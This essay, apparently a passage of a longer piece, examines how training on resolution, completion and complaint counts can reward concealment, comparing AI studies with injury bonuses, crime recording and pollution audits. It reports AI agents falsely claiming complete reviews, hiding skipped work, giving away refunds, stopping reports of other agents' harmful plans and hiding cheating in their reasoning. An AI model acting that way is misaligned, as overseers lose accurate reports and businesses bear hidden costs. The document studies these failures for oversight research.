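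- Fin's page for Apex 2.0 reports the improvement over the previous version in confirmed resolutions. This is the more demanding of the two measures, but a company can report one measure and train on another.

Intercom has done something like this with a different part of Fin. Patel (2025), in *Finetuning Retrieval for Fin*, describes training the model that finds relevant help articles. The training examples were articles that Fin had used or passed over, sorted by a language model's scores for relevance. The resolution rate came in only afterwards, when the team compared the new model with the old one on live customers. (Reid later said that the retrieval model learned heavily from customers' direct feedback, so the method may have changed.)

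### Choosing which version to release

Even if silence doesn't affect the training reward, a company that compares many versions of a model in live use and releases those with the most resolutions selects for whatever raises that count. This selection is slower than reinforcement learning, but it favours the same behaviour.

Reid was aware of this risk and spoke of the need to avoid building "a deflection machine". His team's A/B tests track *soft resolutions*, where the customer stops replying after an answer, and *hard resolutions*, where the customer confirms that the answer helped. Before releasing a model, the team checks that soft resolutions have risen and hard ones haven't fallen. Reid also said the ratio between the two should stay roughly constant.

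Checking the ratio of soft to hard resolutions is a much stronger test than checking only that hard resolutions don't fall. Suppose the old model produces 400 soft and 150 hard resolutions per 1,000 conversations. A new version gives wrong answers in 60 difficult cases that the old one would have handed over, and all 60 customers leave. Soft resolutions rise to 460 and hard ones stay at 150, so the new version passes the weaker test. But the ratio rises from 2.7 to 3.1, which would give a team watching it a reason to read some of the extra silent conversations. Anyone adopting this kind of safeguard should use the ratio and decide in advance how large a change would block a release.

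Confirmed resolutions also have a weakness, which Reid's team discovered by accident. Slower answers almost always led to more resolutions, including more hard ones, although the team had assumed that faster answers would please customers. Reid suggested that a delay may make customers think the chatbot has done more work. If so, the same answer can earn more confirmations because it took longer to arrive. Comparisons between models also become less reliable, because a version that writes longer answers takes more time and may appear better for that reason alone.

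### A remembered rating can change behaviour without training

An agent that keeps records of its past conversations can learn from ratings without being retrained. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) studies agents with fixed model weights that store their past actions and the feedback they received, then consult similar cases when a new request arrives.

In one experiment, a customer-service agent built on Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, went through 100 rounds with simulated users. Every ten rounds, the researchers gave it ten test requests and counted the unsafe responses. The results were stable until round 60, when they worsened sharply. Judging from the logs, the likely cause was a refund that the agent had granted for an unreasonable request between rounds 50 and 60. It received a high rating for this, and from then on it associated refunds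 with high ratings.

The customer in this case knew what had happened and liked it. The business that paid for the refund did not know, and it had no say in the rating. The timing of the collapse may be due to chance, because only one run is described, with ten test requests at each check. The mechanism is more informative than the timing, since a single misleading success was enough to change later decisions.

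The researchers also wrote 40 fixed cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a prepared history of actions and ratings. They tested seven leading models of the time, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. None of the models acted unsafely without the histories, but with them, the models acted against the interests of the user or the business in 71.8% of cases on average. Telling the models to treat the histories as references and decide independently reduced this to 51.4%. The researchers designed the histories to make the wrong action look successful, so these percentages don't estimate how often models would act this way in an ordinary deployment.

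### When customers accept a poor resolution

Agents with no such history also give money away as a shortcut. In *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?*, Ng, Hong and colleagues (2026) built 2,500 simulated complaints from real exchanges between customers and companies on X. Each simulated customer knows the whole story but reveals it gradually, depending on how the agent responds. The agents often offered compensation before they understood the complaint, and did substantially better when they had all the information from the start.

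The study recorded whether each customer accepted the resolution or *disengaged*, meaning that they left without one. Separately, an AI judge scored how fairly the agent had treated the customer, how well it had handled the process and whether the remedy was appropriate. The retail results for four of the models show how far acceptance and quality can diverge:

| Agent | Customers who accepted | Customers who disengaged | Handling score, out of 5 | Average goodwill offered |
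|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97.3% | 2.7% | 3.73 | 26.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 94.3% | 5.7% | 3.30 | 41.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 86.1% | 13.9% | 3.68 | 25.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 51.8% | 48.2% | 2.46 | 29.7 |

Acceptance is somewhat informative, since GPT-5 came first and GPT-4o mini last on both measures. But Qwen3-32B ranked well above DeepSeek-V4-Pro on acceptance, even though DeepSeek-V4-Pro handled complaints better and offered about 40% less goodwill. An objective based on acceptance would therefore favour Qwen3-32B, which spent more of the company's money. The customers and the judge were both language models, so the size of these differences might not be the same for real complaints.

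A rule that counts a customer's silence as success would discard even the information in the acceptance rate. If the customers who disengaged left silently after getting an answer, all four agents would have resolution rates close to 100%, including the one that lost nearly half its customers.

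## Completion scores for autonomous agents

An autonomous agent on a long task, such as reviewing a software project, may open hundreds of files and run commands for hours, and the person who assigned the task may read only its final report. A completion score rewards the agent for finishing, so the score's usefulness depends on how much the grader can see beyond that report.

Suppose an agent has to review 40 files and skips one. It can admit the gap or report a full review. The grader gives 1 point for a report of a full review that it accepts, 0 for a false report that it catches, and h points for a frank partial report. If it catches false reports with probability c, a false report earns 1 − c on average, so it beats a frank one whenever

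1 − c > h.

A grader that checks three random files out of 40 against the agent's log has a 7.5% chance of picking the one the agent skipped. The false report then averages 0.925 points, while an honest report gets 0.5. If the project has 400 files and the agent again skips one, the chance falls to 0.75%. A penalty could make the two reports score equally on average, but the grader would have to deduct nearly 6 points for each false report it caught in the 40-file project and about 66 in the 400-file project.

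The incentive to file a false report arises when long tasks are combined with all-or-nothing marks, or with a grader that never opens the log. Length alone doesn't create it. If frank reports earned credit for the share of files reviewed, they would get 0.975 points in the small project and 0.9975 in the large one, more than the false report's averages of 0.925 and 0.9925.

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) notes that reinforcement learning often gives a long run a single score at the end. If a run with mostly good work and one false sentence scores well, training reinforces the false sentence along with the rest. The paper also notes that finishing a task takes more effort as the task gets harder or more tedious, while claiming to have finished it still takes little effort.

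### How often agents overstate a review

Smyth and colleagues built OverclaimBench, a test suite that measures *overclaiming*, or reporting work that the agent's own record shows it did not do. It has five file-review tasks: turning a software team's backlog into a planning brief, vetting a collection of mathematical proofs, auditing a billing service for security, reviewing an infrastructure configuration, and deciding whether a payments service is ready for release. The files for each task fit within every model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, so no model had to leave any out. The instructions asked the agent to report how it had scoped its review.

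The researchers planted one to four defects in each task. Twelve models attempted each task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three tasks involving code. The researchers counted a file as covered if the agent had read at least one line that appeared in no other file. A judge model then compared each agent's report with the list of files the agent had covered.

| Outcome | Runs | Share of runs | Planted defects missed |
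|---|---|---|---|
| Covered every file | 366 | 32.1% | 32.4% |
| Incomplete, and admitted it | 152 | 13.3% | 76.8% |
| Incomplete, gap not mentioned | 213 | 18.7% | 42.0% |
| Incomplete, but claimed a full review | 409 | 35.9% | 58.2% |

Agents left the review incomplete in 67.9% of runs, and in 80.4% of those they misled the user, either by making a false claim or by not mentioning the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that covered every file, because they hadn't read the evidence. Agents reported 83.2% of defects when they had read all the relevant lines and 1.8% when they hadn't. A false claim also gives the user no reason to look again for the missed defects.

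The honest reviews missed the most defects. Reviews with false claims found 41.8% of the defects and reviews with admissions found 23.2%, so a reward for defects found would have favoured the false claims. This comparison doesn't test disclosure itself, because the honest and dishonest runs did different work, and admissions were more common in the proof review, where the defects were harder to spot. But it does show that rewarding a real result, and not just the appearance of one, needn't favour candour.

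Models misled users in different ways. Grok-4.6 falsely claimed full coverage in only 9.8% of its incomplete reviews, but failed to mention the gap in 65.9%. Claude Opus 5 never silently omitted the gap, but falsely claimed full coverage in 59.0%. An objective that penalised only explicit false claims would favour Grok's behaviour, although Grok misled users more often overall than Claude did. GPT-5.6-luna had the highest overall rate, at 96.2%. More capable models in the Claude and GPT families were no more honest about incomplete reviews than less capable ones.

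In a separate experiment with 1,200 runs, the researchers either required or prohibited *subagents*, helper agents to which the main agent can assign part of the work. Requiring them led to more complete reviews. Among the reviews that were still incomplete, however, the share that misled the user rose for the Claude models and stayed near 100% for the GPT models. Delegation puts the main agent in much the same position as the human, since it too depends on reports of work that something else did. (It may also have changed which reviews stayed incomplete, so the rise doesn't prove that delegation makes an agent less honest.)

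These percentages describe demanding tasks, and an agent that reviews three short files could behave much better. Smyth and colleagues used large, scattered sets of files partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce overclaiming. They also developed the tasks mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against Anthropic's models.

### What training might have taught

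OverclaimBench measures behaviour after training but doesn't test what caused it. Smyth and colleagues offer two explanations, and in both, training doesn't distinguish finishing a task from claiming to have finished it.

Training on completion scores could teach an agent to report unfinished work as complete in two ways. In the first, the grader can't distinguish true reports of completion from false ones. It gives high marks to convincing summaries and may score a frank partial report below a false complete one, so training penalises disclosure. This calls for graders with better evidence. In the second, the grader is always right, because the training tasks are easy enough that the model always does what it reports. A model that learned to claim completion would then score the same as one that learned to complete the work, and the two would behave differently only when deployed on harder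 tasks. This calls for harder training tasks, since even a perfect grader would find no false reports to penalise on the easy ones.

OpenAI attributed false claims by its o3 model to graders that had rewarded attempts that looked successful. It reported reducing such claims by training on impossible tasks and rewarding admissions of failure. The three GPT-5.6 models in OverclaimBench came out later, and 93.6% of their incomplete reviews misled the user. OverclaimBench has no matching results from before OpenAI's remedy, so this doesn't show that the remedy failed. A model that has learned to admit that a task is impossible also might still not admit that it skipped part of a possible one.

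### Greenblatt's account of apparent success

In the April 2026 Redwood Research essay *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, Ryan Greenblatt describes using Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 for large programming and research tasks. The agents often oversold their work, played down problems and stopped early while claiming to have finished. Greenblatt calls this *apparent-success-seeking*, a tendency to try to appear to have done well on many kinds of task, possibly at the expense of other goals. Greenblatt suspects it comes from a jumble of habits that scored well in training rather than a deliberate plan, and had not seen Anthropic's models tell a direct and obviously intentional lie.

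In one example, an agent ran a script to set up new machines. The script printed errors showing that it had failed, but the agent reported that the task was done. In another, Greenblatt asked an agent to convert a program to *asynchronous* code, which can start one operation while another is waiting. The agent wrote asynchronous versions of most functions, but the program kept using the old ones. The existing tests passed because they still tested the old code. The agent described this in its report as an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility.

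When asked directly whether it had followed all the instructions, an agent typically admitted at once that it hadn't. The information was therefore available to the model, although Greenblatt is unsure how prominent it was while the agent wrote its report. (A developer could train a model to give such an answer every time, as researchers have tried with confessions.)

Using a second AI as a reviewer helped, but the write-ups sometimes persuaded the reviewers that were supposed to check them. Runs that cheated got less done but looked better. If the graders used in training are as easily persuaded, they will reward the same kind of write-up. Greenblatt expects that the main cause of the agents' behavior is how developers grade tasks that are hard to check. He guesses that training rewarded agents for skipping the parts where a failure would be obvious and not mentioning that they had skipped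 them.

Several other explanations could account for some of this:

- The agent may stop because it is running out of room. Opus 4.5 often finished just before it filled its context window, and training may have taught it that going over the limit is risky.
- It may lack the skill to notice a flaw or to design a good test.
- A rule against one kind of cheating may have spread too far. Greenblatt suggests that the agent may have avoided changing existing tests in the asynchronous task because training had punished such changes as cheating.
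- Agents tend to continue in the style of what they have just read, so one sloppy or misleading write-up can lead to another.

Running out of room in the context window could explain why an agent stops, but not why it fails to mention that it stopped. It also poorly explains the OverclaimBench results, where the files fitted in the window, though a habit of stopping early could persist even when there is plenty of room. Lack of skill explains some missed flaws, but not the failed script, which the agent knew about. In experiments described in *why do models task game*, whether DeepSeek v4 Pro gamed its task depended on what it believed about oversight, the grader's ability and whether partial success earned points. This is also evidence against a purely crude habit. The effect of beliefs about partial success suggests that the size of h may affect a model's choices even after training.

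None of this establishes that grading caused the behaviour. Greenblatt's evidence is one heavy user's experience, mostly with two models from one company and on unusually difficult tasks. To test whether grading was the cause, researchers would have to measure how much each part of the training signal favours a misleading report. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common.

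Greenblatt estimated about a 70% chance that the problem would be greatly reduced within a year on similar work, and about a 45% chance that it would almost disappear. He considered it very likely to persist on tasks where even experts disagree about what a good result is. OverclaimBench tested newer models than Greenblatt used, on work that a program can check from the log, and still found the problem in most incomplete reviews.

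### When agents stop reporting one another

Overseers depend on agents to report both their own actions and those of other agents. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) studied how this reporting changed while they trained a model to work in teams. One agent acts as chief executive and hires up to eight specialists, all copies of the same model. The agents share files and a message board and work under a time limit. Training rewards the team's result without estimating each agent's contribution.

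The researchers tested ten versions of the model, saved between steps 50 and 200 of training, in three invented scenarios with 30 runs per version. In each scenario, the agents could refuse to take part in something harmful and could also tell a human about it.

| Scenario | Reporting measured | Step 50 | Later in training | Step 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents can take control from a human committee | Runs that alerted an inspector-general | 100% | At most 7% from step 100 | At most 7% |
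| Other agents plan a cyberattack | Runs that alerted the evaluations team | 77% | 20% at step 100, 0–3% from step 150 | 0% |
| Engineers must sign a doctored safety report | Engineers who told the regulator | 68% | 36–38% at steps 165–170, 68% at step 190 | 53% |

No agent took control from the committee or joined the planned cyberattack, and at least 99% of engineers refused to sign at every stage. But reports of the attack fell from 77% of runs to none, and a safety test that counted only refusals would have shown almost no change.

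Up to step 180, at least one agent noticed the problem and considered alerting the evaluations team in 97–100% of the cyberattack runs, even though hardly any run produced a report by then. The share of runs in which an agent considered it fell to 70% at step 200.

Zarov and colleagues suspect that reporting declined because training never rewarded it. Their agents earned reward for the team's result, and telling an outsider didn't improve that result. This resembles the displacement in Hochberg's model, where honest reports disappear without being punished. The whistleblowing scenario fits this explanation less well, because reporting there fell by almost half and then returned to its starting level, although training still didn't reward it. The difference between steps 50 and 200 was not statistically significant.

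The researchers acknowledge that their experiments don't isolate the cause of the decline. They did not train a comparable model to work alone, so the decline may come from reinforcement learning in general rather than the shared reward. Zero reports in 30 runs is also compatible with a true reporting rate of up to about 10%. In the earlier cyberattack tests, the agents urging the attack all ran on the version from step 150, but from step 186 they ran on the version under test. This change complicates only the later cyberattack results, and reporting had already collapsed by then.

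Reviewers can still learn from the cyberattack and takeover results that refusing to do harm and telling someone about it are separate behaviours, and that a completion score gives an agent no reason to keep telling anyone. Zarov and colleagues plan to try rewarding external reports.

### When the grader reads the reasoning too

Letting the grader read the agent's working can help catch a misleading final report, but only if the working stays informative. Grading the working can change what the agent writes in it.

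*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that Google accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning during a training run. The share of unmentioned cheating rose from 11.2% to 36.4% in that run. Dragan and Popa give the result as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

The figures that Cheng quotes from the company's safety report also show how badly a team could misread such a run. Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start, and the 26% rise in features associated with cheating means that it took 126 at the end. Unmentioned shortcuts would then have risen from about 11 to 46, while those it mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80. Yet words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent. A team that tracked those words would have thought that cheating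 had fallen by more than half, when it had probably risen. (The calculation is rough, because a feature associated with cheating isn't the same as a confirmed case.)

A model's reasoning can become misleading even when no penalty targets admissions of cheating. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, researchers trained open models in environments where the scoring could be exploited. When they added a KL penalty, which discourages a model from moving far from its original behaviour, the model learned to cheat while its reasoning described solving the problem properly. This is possibly because the original model would rarely have talked openly about cheating, so the penalty discouraged it.

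A record of commands and their results is safer evidence than the agent's explanation, because the agent doesn't write the record freely. OverclaimBench relied on such records. The records still need protection from the agent, as the disguised commands in OpenAI's July 2026 tests showed.

### Tired overseers and the next round of training

The chance of catching a false report also depends on who reads it. Mitchell and colleagues propose a feedback loop that starts with agents that repeatedly ask for approval while producing more material than anyone can follow. In this proposed loop, training on tired overseers' approvals makes later reviews shallower.

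In a hypothetical example, an alert overseer catches 60% of false reports and a tired one catches 20%. An honest report of partial completion scores half a point from either. A false report scores one point if missed and none if caught, so it averages 0.4 points with an alert overseer and 0.8 with a tired one. If tired overseers do a share t of the reviews, the false report averages 0.4 + 0.4t, which exceeds half a point when t is above 25%. Training could therefore favour false reports even if overseers were alert for most of their reviews.

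The case for the loop rests on argument rather than measurement, though research supports parts of it. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated a coding agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do, and assumed code was correct if it passed its tests. Other studies they cite link long use of automated systems to weaker vigilance and skills. Work on approval training, including the experiments by Wen and colleagues, supports the claim that models can learn to exploit a rater's weaknesses.

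People may also adapt, as they did when they learned to judge search results. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns documents for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent asks for permission to act, often while a plan is still running. Another objection is that developers increasingly use AI feedback instead of human ratings, which would weaken a loop that depends on human fatigue. An AI grader doesn't get tired, but the reviewers in Greenblatt's projects still accepted misleading write-ups.

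Mitchell and colleagues suggest looking for the loop directly by tracking whether an agent's reports become more confident or easier to skim as its overseer shows more signs of fatigue. They propose this as a new method and give no results. Even a clear correlation would not show whether the agent was adapting to tired overseers or its style was tiring them.

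## What workplaces and public bodies show about counts of reported problems

Companies and governments rewarded low counts of reported problems long before anyone trained an AI system on such a count. As with complaints, the count equals the number of problems multiplied by the share that people report. In some of these cases, investigators also checked for problems independently, which shows how much of a low count came from underreporting.

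### Injury-free bonuses

Many employers give workers cash or prizes when a set period passes with few or no reported injuries. *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), by GAO, an investigative office of the US Congress, estimated that 22% of American manufacturers did this in 2010, including 45% of those with at least 250 workers. BP's refinery in Texas City had tied bonuses to low injury rates before a 2005 explosion there killed 15 workers and injured 180 others. An independent panel later found that workers had feared reprisals for reporting risky conditions.

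Several experts GAO interviewed thought such bonuses discourage reporting, particularly when an injury is easy to hide and the reward is large. They expected more pressure not to report when one worker's report costs the whole team its bonus.

Research gave this view little support. GAO found only two studies that had measured the effect of safety rewards on reporting, and neither found any. Only one covered bonuses for low injury rates, and it asked nurses in two states how often they thought injuries were reported. Researchers seldom have the medical records they would need to identify workers who hid an injury. An earlier case study, *Under-reporting of work-related disorders in the workplace*, had concluded that safety incentives had an indirect but significant negative influence on reporting. Its interviews with managers also showed that their goal of having no reported injuries created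 barriers to reporting.

In a later survey, Lipscomb, Nolan and colleagues (2013) questioned 1,020 apprentices anonymously in their training classrooms (*Safety, Incentives, and the Reporting of Work-Related Injuries Among Union Carpenters*). The table gives the share who thought workers on their current site reported injuries always or most of the time.

| Practice on the site | Sites with it | Sites without it |
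|---|---|---|
| Rewards for individuals without injuries | 56% | 45% |
| Rewards for groups with few reported injuries | 57% | 46% |
| Rewards for supervisors with few reported injuries | 47% | 47% |
| Discipline, or threats of it, for injured workers | 24% | 48% |

Reporting was about half as common where employers disciplined injured workers, but slightly more common where they offered rewards. The rewards may not explain that second difference, because sites with rewards also tended to have safety coaching, and their managers may have taken safety more seriously in general. The figure for discipline is based on only 70 apprentices, and all the figures are apprentices' impressions of what co-workers did. One apprentice described how a bonus could discourage reporting: "Don't report it and we'll get a bonus at 100 days." Another thought that prizes made people try harder to be safe.

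The evidence against punishing people who report an injury is therefore stronger than the evidence against rewarding a low count. One possible reason is that workers have much more to fear from losing a job than from losing a bonus. In the survey, 22% of the apprentices felt they couldn't report an injury without worrying about their job, although 64% felt they could. Training objectives can differ in a similar way. A penalty for admitted faults applies to every admission, while a complaint count penalises an admission only if the customer then complains.

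A low count can also reduce later oversight. The US workplace safety regulator, OSHA, uses injury records to decide which sites to inspect, so a site that hides its injuries may be inspected less often. One OSHA programme exempts employers from routine inspections if they have good safety systems and relatively low injury rates. In 2011, OSHA prohibited participants from paying bonuses for low injury rates.

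### Crimes that police did not record

A police force can reduce its recorded crime by preventing crimes or by failing to record them. *Crime Recording* (2014), by the police inspectorate HMIC, reports how often forces in England and Wales failed to record crimes. HMIC visited all 43 forces and audited a sample of the crimes reported to them.

The forces had failed to record 19% of these crimes, or more than 800,000 a year by HMIC's estimate. The unrecorded share was 26% for sexual offences and 33% for violence. Police had also cancelled some crimes after recording them, which the rules allow only if further evidence shows that no crime took place. Inspectors reviewed 3,246 cancellations and found that 664 were wrong, including more than 200 for rape. In over 800 cases, inspectors found no evidence that anyone had told the victim. A victim who believes an investigation is still open has no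 reason to challenge the decision, so the mistake is less likely to come to light.

A police force judged on its crime count would look worse if it recorded crimes honestly. If it went from recording 81% of reported crimes to recording all of them, its count would rise by 23% (1 ÷ 0.81), although no more people had become victims. Its count of violent crimes would rise by 49%. A force that gradually recorded a smaller share of reported crimes would appear to be reducing crime.

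It is less clear that targets caused the failures. Inspectors looked for hard evidence of dishonest manipulation, found relatively little, and mainly blamed poor supervision and poor knowledge of the rules. Russell Webster, who writes about crime policy, reports that gaps in knowledge accounted for 21% of the errors and inadequate supervision for almost a quarter. However, several forces admitted to HMIC that pressure to perform had distorted their recording in the past. Public Sector Executive reports that in HMIC's survey of more than 17,000 officers and staff, 39% of those responsible for recording decisions mentioned performance and other pressures. In NPCC's *Police will work to ensure that the reporting and recording of crime* (2014), Jeff Farrar, the police lead on crime recording, included "target culture" among the pressures.

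Poor supervision and pressure from targets can also combine to lower the count. An officer who doesn't know the rules will make some mistakes that raise the count and others that lower it, but a chief who wants a lower count has more reason to look into the ones that raise it. The remaining errors would then favour the force even if nobody had lied. HMIC didn't test this explanation, but it found that recording improved rapidly once leaders recognised the problem, as in Kent and Merseyside, which suggests that forces could have recorded far more crimes all along.

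HMIC could measure the gap because it had evidence of what people had reported as well as what the police had recorded. The national statistics also include a separate survey that asks the public about crime. An officer who leaves a crime out of the police record doesn't remove it from the survey or from the evidence of what people reported.

### Hospital units where better teams reported more errors

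When counts depend on staff reporting their own mistakes, the worst team may have the lowest count. In *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, Edmondson (1996) found that detected rates of drug errors across eight hospital units were higher where staff rated their nurse manager and unit more highly. She had expected units with better leadership and working relationships to make fewer errors.

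According to CIO Insight's *Organizational Behavior*, the best units appeared to make more than ten times as many errors as the worst. Edmondson then brought in a second researcher to observe the units and interview their staff, without telling him what she had found or suspected. In the two units that reported the most mistakes, nurses described mistakes as "natural and normal to document". Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill* describes other units with punitive managers, where one nurse recalled being treated like a badly behaved two-year-old after an error. Managers in the more open units discussed their own mistakes with staff.

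Edmondson concluded that a detected error rate depends on both the number of errors and people's willingness to report them, and that this willingness may matter more when errors have serious consequences. Suppose an open unit makes 20 errors and reports 16 of them (80%), while a punitive unit makes 40 and reports 4 (10%). A hospital that rewarded the lower count would reward the punitive unit, which made twice as many errors.

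The study covered only eight units, and nobody knew how many errors each had really made. Some of the units with high counts may have treated patients who needed more drugs, which gives staff more chances to err. But the second researcher's observations support Edmondson's explanation, and so does some later work on injuries. GAO reviewed four studies of whether a good safety culture affects the reporting of injuries or accidents, and three found that it made reporting more likely.

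A hospital that begins to treat mistakes more openly should therefore expect the number of reported mistakes to rise at first. If it judges the change by that number, it may take the rise as a sign of failure and abandon a change that is working.

### Two models of pleasing the person who judges

The economist Canice Prendergast has explained two ways an incentive can stop accurate information from reaching a supervisor. In *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (1993), a manager pays a worker to investigate something the manager can't observe directly. The manager has only a private impression of the truth, and pays the worker more the closer the report is to that impression. The worker has some evidence and some idea of what the manager thinks.

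The report that pays best is the worker's best guess at the manager's impression. The worker's evidence helps with this guess, because the manager's impression also has some connection to the truth. But so does any hint of the manager's opinion, and the worker moves the report towards it. In a simple version, the worker's evidence, the manager's impression and the worker's idea of that impression all contain independent errors of the same typical size, and neither person has any other information. The best-paid report is then

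report = ⅓ × the worker's finding + ⅔ × what the worker thinks the manager believes.

A worker who finds a project will be nine weeks late, but thinks the manager expects it on time, reports a delay of three weeks. The manager may suspect the worker has understated the delay but can't fully correct for this without knowing what the worker thought the manager believed. A worker with no idea of the manager's opinion would report all nine weeks.

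A flat wage also removes the reason to slant the report, but it leaves no financial reason to investigate properly. Prendergast shows that an employer who relies on this kind of judgement has to trade off workers' effort against their honesty.

The model describes sycophancy well. An annotator who marks an answer by comparing it with their own belief acts like the manager, and a user who states an opinion in a question gives the assistant the kind of hint the worker gets. The model also explains why an assistant may be more accurate with users who don't state their opinions. It assumes that the worker chooses the report to maximise pay, but training can slant a system's answers in the same way even if the system makes no such calculation.

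*The Limits of Bureaucratic Efficiency* (Prendergast, 2003) considers officials who decide whether people should receive something, such as a benefit. Their superiors learn about mistakes mainly from complaints. People who are wrongly refused will complain, but people who receive a benefit by mistake won't. An official can therefore avoid complaints by granting the benefit even to people who shouldn't receive it.

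In a hypothetical example, 100 people apply for a benefit and 60 are entitled to it. One official decides carefully and is right about 90% of the people who are entitled and 90% of those who are not. Another official approves everyone.

| Official | Wrong refusals | Wrong approvals | Mistakes that applicants would complain about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decides carefully | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Approves everyone | 0 | 40 | 0 |

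The careful official makes a quarter as many mistakes but has the worse record. Even perfect investigation of complaints wouldn't solve this, because nobody complains about the 40 wrong approvals. Prendergast shows that when officials have a strong incentive to give in, an organisation may do best to ignore some justified complaints. Some of the unresponsiveness that people dislike in public offices may therefore keep officials from approving too much.

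The official who approves everyone is like the customer-service agent that learned to associate refunds with high ratings. An objective based on complaints can fail when mistakes are hidden, and also when customers are glad not to report them.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In a field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, a regulator changed who chose, paid and checked the auditors reporting on plants' pollution. The state's High Court had introduced independent audits for heavily polluting plants in 1996. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who measured pollution three times a year and reported to the regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. In principle, an auditor who filed false reports could lose the right to work as an auditor.

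Regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but proper measurements at a typical textile plant would have cost the auditor about 40,000, so some auditors probably did not take all the readings they reported.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, studied 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat for two years. They randomly chose about half for a new system, which made four changes:

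- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
- Engineering colleges re-checked a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning the plant.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the re-checks. The more accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

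Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-checked plants under the old system. Auditors had reported that 93% of these plants met the limit for particulates (fine particles in smoke), but the re-checks found that only 41% did. Most of the false readings fell just below the limit, which made the plant appear to comply without looking suspiciously good.

| Particulate readings at 75–100% of the limit | Auditors' reports | Re-checks |
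|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

Plants cutting their pollution only as far as the law required can't be the main reason the original readings clustered just below the limit, because the readings from the re-checks didn't cluster there.

Across all the pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system reduced this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. It didn't simply attract more honest firms, because some auditing firms worked under both systems at once. The same firms reported 18 percentage points fewer readings as within the limit when they worked under the new system. (When Duflo and colleagues compared these firms' readings directly with the re-checks, the effect was smaller and not statistically significant.)

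About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports this as a fall of 28%. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the fall in air pollution was not statistically significant. Limiting the influence of the top 1% of readings reduces the estimate to 0.11 standard deviations, because a few plants under the old system were extremely dirty.

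The share of readings within the legal limit rose by a statistically insignificant 2.7 percentage points. More honest reports reduced pollution only at the dirtiest plants, where the regulator was most likely to act on them. The regulator threatened closure or ordered the plant's power cut off in over 70% of cases where it found pollution at more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where pollution was below one and a half times the limit.

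Duflo and colleagues tested the changes as a package, so they can't tell how much each contributed. They argue that the parts depended on one another. Without re-checks, auditors could keep the higher fee and still invent readings. If plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency could still win auditors work, which would counteract the re-checks. Random assignment would do little if the fee didn't cover the cost of measuring. Reported pollution jumped in the new system when the accuracy bonus began, which is some separate evidence that the bonus had an effect, but other changes at the start of that year could have contributed.

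Gujarat introduced random assignment and fixed fees across the state in January 2015. 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019) reports that four years later the state had still not introduced independent on-site re-checks, and officials were scrutinising the audit reports instead. Officials can notice an odd figure in a report but can't tell from it whether the auditor took the reading. The 80% reduction may therefore not apply to the state-wide version.

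India has since adopted part of the design nationally. Its environmental audit rules of August 2025 assign auditors at random, according to Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance*. Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* argues that the country will also need pooled fees and repeat audits, because auditors become lenient when their income depends on satisfied clients.

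### How far the comparison with AI training goes

In the old audit market, plants could keep auditors who gave them good reports and replace the others. Lenient auditors got more of the work, so lenient auditing would have become more common even if no individual auditor had changed. AI training selects among a model's behaviours in a similar way when it rewards whatever satisfies the grader.

The comparison is weaker for behaviour that depends on fear. Some of the carpenters feared that reporting an injury would cost them their jobs, and nurses under punitive managers risked humiliation. A model in training has no career to protect, so a remedy that works by reassuring people may not carry over, although the model can still learn to keep quiet if admissions score badly. Edmondson's open managers made it safe to admit a mistake. A developer could tell a model that mistakes are welcome, which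 might make it more candid in that conversation, but further training would still discourage admissions if they lowered its score.

People also report problems for reasons unrelated to any reward from their employer. A nurse may record an error because a patient could be harmed, and almost half of the apprentices thought injuries on their site were usually reported, despite the pressures they described. Models can have similar habits, perhaps learned from human writing. The Avalon-M1 engineers, for example, still reported a doctored document late in training. But training directly adjusts whatever produces a model's behaviour, while a bonus doesn't directly change a worker's conscience. Unrewarded candour may therefore last longer in a workforce than in a model, and if a model loses it, every copy of that model loses it too.

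The most important difference for anyone who wants to copy the Gujarat design is that people respond to consequences they merely expect. Duflo and colleagues estimate that doing the work properly cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more per plant than taking no readings. In the first year, accurate and invented reports earned the same fee, so inventing them was more profitable by that amount. In the second year, the gap between the highest and lowest fees was 17,500 rupees, which still didn't cover the extra cost. Yet auditors in the new system reported more pollution from the start. They may have worried that the regulator would drop them or take away their licence, although the trial had set no such penalty in its first year.

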